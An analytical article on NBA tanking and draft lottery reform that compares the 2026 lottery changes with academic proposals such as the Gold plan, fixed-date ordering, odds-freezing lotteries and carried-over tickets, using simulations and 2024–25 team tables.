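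It will be more useful to compare the end of the 2027 season with the end of the 2026 season. Five teams won fewer than 18 per cent of their games after the All-Star break in 2026, which had never happened before, according to WCCB Charlotte's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026). Even if no team does so badly in 2027, the new lottery may not be the reason, because the 2026 draft class was unusually strong and gave teams more reason to lose.

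*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* suggests testing for tanking more precisely by calculating how much one more loss on a given date changes the value of a team's pick, rather than labelling teams as tanking or not. For example, two teams might both be tenth in March, but only one might still own its pick. If teams that own their picks get worse more often than teams that have traded them away, the lottery is a likely cause.

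The early standings are a better guide to who will get the help. *Rockets, tied for NBA's best record, have highest odds for No. 1* (Amico, 2026) reports that by 2 December, Houston was tied for the league's best record and had the best odds of picking first. A team that good can be in the lottery only through other teams' picks. FanSided's *NBA Draft Lottery odds today put Rockets in control* (2026) also listed Oklahoma City, Memphis and Charlotte among the teams that would do well in the lottery based on the November standings.

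Traded picks can help strong teams under any lottery, but the new one makes a middling team's pick much more valuable because the tenth-worst team's chance of picking first has risen from 3 to 8.1 per cent. In May, CBS Sports' *NBA Draft Lottery reform winners and losers* predicted that some of the best teams would benefit.

### Rewarding wins after elimination

Other proposals preserve more of the draft's help for weak teams by using information that the final standings leave out. The Gold plan, which Adam Gold proposed in 2010, gives the first pick to the team that wins the most games after being eliminated from playoff contention. Weak teams have an advantage because they are eliminated earlier and so have more games left to win. *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (Benesh, 2026) notes that the Professional Women's Hockey League uses the plan, but the paper does not examine how the league's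 teams have responded.

This plan gives a team a reason to win after it is eliminated, but it may also give the team a reason to lose before then, because an earlier elimination leaves more time to collect wins. A team could rest its best players until it is eliminated and then bring them back. *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (Highley, Duncan and Volkov, 2026) concludes that the plan prevents tanking only if every team tries its hardest until elimination, which NBA teams often don't do.

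The plan may also fail the weakest teams. Kazachkov and Vardi (2020), in *On Tanking and Competitive Balance*, point out that a team too weak to win any games would probably get the worst pick.

The economist Liam Lenten proposed a related rule, under which the first team eliminated from the playoff race picks first. This helps very weak teams, and no team can improve its draft position after it is eliminated. But a team that has given up hope of the playoffs can still lose on purpose to be eliminated sooner.

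Both rules also depend on the date a team is eliminated from the playoffs, which can be hard to work out. Suppose one playoff place is left, and a team is two wins behind two rivals with two games to go. It can catch them only if it wins twice and they both lose twice. If the rivals still have to play each other, one of them must win, so the team is already out. Kazachkov and Vardi had to solve about 40 to 45 optimization problems per simulated season to find these dates.

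In Benesh's version of the Gold plan, the date isn't known until the season is over. The league counts the losses of the sixth-placed team in each conference, the last to be sure of a playoff place. Every other team's date is the day its losses passed that number, and its score is the number of games it won afterwards.

In 2023–24, for example, New Orleans finished sixth in the West with 33 losses. Portland lost its 34th game on 2 February and won six more games after that, so it would have scored 6. Under the original Gold plan, Portland would have been eliminated on 11 March and scored 3.

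Portland could not have known its date in advance. If New Orleans had won its last game of the season, in April, Portland's date would have been 28 January, and Portland would have benefited from winning its 29 January game rather than losing it.

This uncertainty covers only part of the season. Since 2000, the sixth-placed team has lost between 28 and 41 games in a full season, so a team that wants a high pick should still lose until it has 29 losses and try to win once it has 42. In between, it has to guess. Benesh thinks most teams would want to win at least half their games. That is a large improvement on wanting to lose nearly all of them, but the plan still rewards losing in the autumn.

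Benesh applied the score to four past seasons. In 2023–24, Houston won half its games but had the highest score, 16, of any team that missed the playoffs. Detroit, the worst team, scored 11. Teams might have played differently if the plan had been in effect.

### Fixing the order before the season ends

Kazachkov and Vardi propose a simpler rule. The league announces a date in advance, and the teams that later miss the playoffs pick in reverse order of their records on that date. An eliminated team has a reason to lose before that date, but usually not after it.

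They prove exactly when a team should lose, assuming it values the playoffs enough to keep trying while it has any chance of reaching them. After the date, a team can still gain by losing in one odd case. Suppose team B was just behind team A on the date, and team C was just ahead of A. A has since been eliminated, while B and C are competing for the last playoff place. If B misses the playoffs, it picks before A. If A loses to B and B takes the place instead of C, B leaves the queue and A moves up. In preliminary simulations, this situation arose in only four or five games per season.

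Their main simulation has thirty teams and 1,305 games per season. Some teams lose on purpose once they seem to be out of the race, and others never do. The table shows the results when half the teams are willing to tank:

| When the league fixes the order | Games lost on purpose per season |
|---|---|
| End of the season | About 100 |
| Seven-eighths of the way through | About 43 |
| Five-sixths of the way through | About 29 |

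An earlier date gives the league fewer results to judge the teams by. If nobody tanks, the final standings put about 17 of the 91 pairs of non-playoff teams in the wrong order, and an order fixed at either of the earlier dates gets 19 or 20 wrong. But when between 8 and 23 teams are willing to tank, the earlier order is more accurate, because most tanking happens late in the season and can hide which teams are really weak.

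The simulation probably overstates how much tanking the rule would prevent. Its teams start tanking when they seem to be out of the playoff race, and an earlier date doesn't make them start sooner. A real team could anticipate the date and start tanking in December. Kazachkov and Vardi also leave out teams that plan to lose for a whole season, as some NBA teams may have done in 2025–26.

Banchio and Munro propose a lottery in which each team's chance of the first pick equals its current chance of finishing last. The league updates these chances after every game and freezes them all as soon as any team would gain by losing, rather than on a fixed date. To check this, the league compares the value of the increase in a team's playoff chances from a win with the value of the increase in its chance of the pick from a loss. For example, if a playoff place is worth ten times as much as the pick,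 and a loss would raise a team's chance of the pick by 3 percentage points, the league freezes the chances if a win would raise the team's playoff chances by less than 0.3 points.

They prove that no team ever gains by losing under this rule, and that no other rule that stops at the same moment gets the pick closer to the worst team on average. They tested it on the seasons from 1985 to 1989, when the NBA used the equal lottery and teams presumably weren't losing on purpose. Under their rule, the worst team would have had a 38.6 per cent chance of the first pick on average, compared with 11 to 14 per cent under the equal lottery. The odds would have frozen after about 45 per cent of the season.

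Under a lottery that froze the odds before the season ended, the Los Angeles Clippers, who won only 12 games in 1987, would have had a 59 per cent chance of winning that year. San Antonio would have had a 17.4 per cent chance, a higher chance than two teams that finished below it, because it was doing worse than they were when the odds froze. Teams that went on to make the playoffs would have had a combined 3 per cent chance.

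Those results assume that a playoff place is worth at least ten times as much as the first pick, which is hard to believe when a future superstar is available. If teams value the pick more than the league thinks, the odds freeze too late and some teams gain by losing early. If the league assumes a much lower value for the playoffs, the odds may freeze before it has learned much about which teams are weak. Highley and colleagues add that some teams have so little hope of the playoffs that they would want to lose from the first game, so no part of the standings would be free of deliberate losing. They also think fans would struggle to follow the calculation.

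### Carrying chances over from year to year

Highley and colleagues judge teams by several years of playoff results instead of one season's record. Every team that misses the playoffs gets 1,000 lottery tickets, however many games it lost, and keeps its unused tickets for later years. Success reduces the total:

| Reduction in tickets | Draft result | Playoff result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | First pick | Champion |
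| 75% | Second pick | Lost in the final |
| 50% | Third pick | Lost in the conference finals |
| 25% | Fourth pick | Lost in the second round |

A team that loses in the first round keeps its tickets but sits out that year's lottery. A team gains nothing by losing more games, but its chance of a top pick grows over years of failure. The WNBA also uses more than one season, but it combines two years of regular-season records, so a single loss can improve a team's position in two drafts.

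Highley and colleagues prove their formal result for a simpler version of the lottery. Each team gets one ticket for every year in which it fails to win a playoff series, and winning one resets its total to zero. The team that has gone longest without a series win therefore has the best chance of the first pick. Teams cannot trade picks. The proof assumes that a series win is worth more to a team than any pick. Each game a team wins makes a series win more likely, so the team should always try to win.

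The assumption about values is the weak point, as it is in Banchio and Munro's rule. A team that expects to lose in the first round might prefer to miss the playoffs, collect another 1,000 tickets and enter the lottery. Detroit had 3,000 tickets, by Highley and colleagues' count, when it made the playoffs in 2025 and lost in the first round. If it had taken Atlanta's place in the lottery, it would have had 4,000 tickets and about a 7.6 per cent chance of picking first. A team in tenth place has much the same incentive under the 3-2-1 lottery.

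To keep playoff teams from losing on purpose to get into the lottery, Highley and colleagues would survey journalists and analysts before each season. If at least half thought the draft class was strong enough to make playoff teams tank, the league would also let teams that lost in the first round of the playoffs, or in later rounds, into the lottery. The survey would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than other respondents had predicted, which gives them a reason to be honest. But letting playoff teams in also reduces the help for weak teams.

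An eliminated team could also try to change who else is in the lottery by losing on purpose to a rival with many tickets, so that the rival makes the playoffs and a team with few tickets misses them. In a simulation of 1,000 seasons, this raised the best-placed team's chance in the lottery from 13.9 to 14.5 per cent on average, and by 3 percentage points at most. That gain is too small to justify the risk of being caught throwing a game.

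Highley and colleagues concede that protected picks are a bigger problem. They would let teams protect a traded pick only if it landed in the top four. Their simulation also shows that no team stays at the bottom forever, but the simulated teams always try to win, so it can't show whether real teams would try to win.

These rules would have distributed help quite differently in the 2024–25 season. The first three columns of odds give each team's chance of getting the first pick, and the last column gives its place in Benesh's ranking of the fourteen teams that missed the playoffs.

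| Team | Wins and losses | Odds at the time | 3-2-1 lottery | Carried-over tickets | Benesh's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 17–65 | 14.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 7th |
| Washington | 18–64 | 14.0% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 2nd |
| Philadelphia | 24–58 | 10.5% | 8.1% | 2.0% | 14th |
| Toronto | 30–52 | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 1st |
| Chicago | 39–43 | 1.8% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 3rd |
| Sacramento | 40–42 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 14.4% | 12th |

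Philadelphia, which many people accused of tanking that year, does far worse under both academic proposals than under the 3-2-1 lottery. It had made the playoffs in each of the previous seven seasons, so it had few tickets, and it won only three games after its date in Benesh's plan. Carried-over tickets favour Sacramento, a nearly average team with a long history of failure, over Washington, which was much weaker but had picked second the year before. These records come from a season in which losing improved a team's odds, so some teams might have finished in a different place in the standings under another rule.
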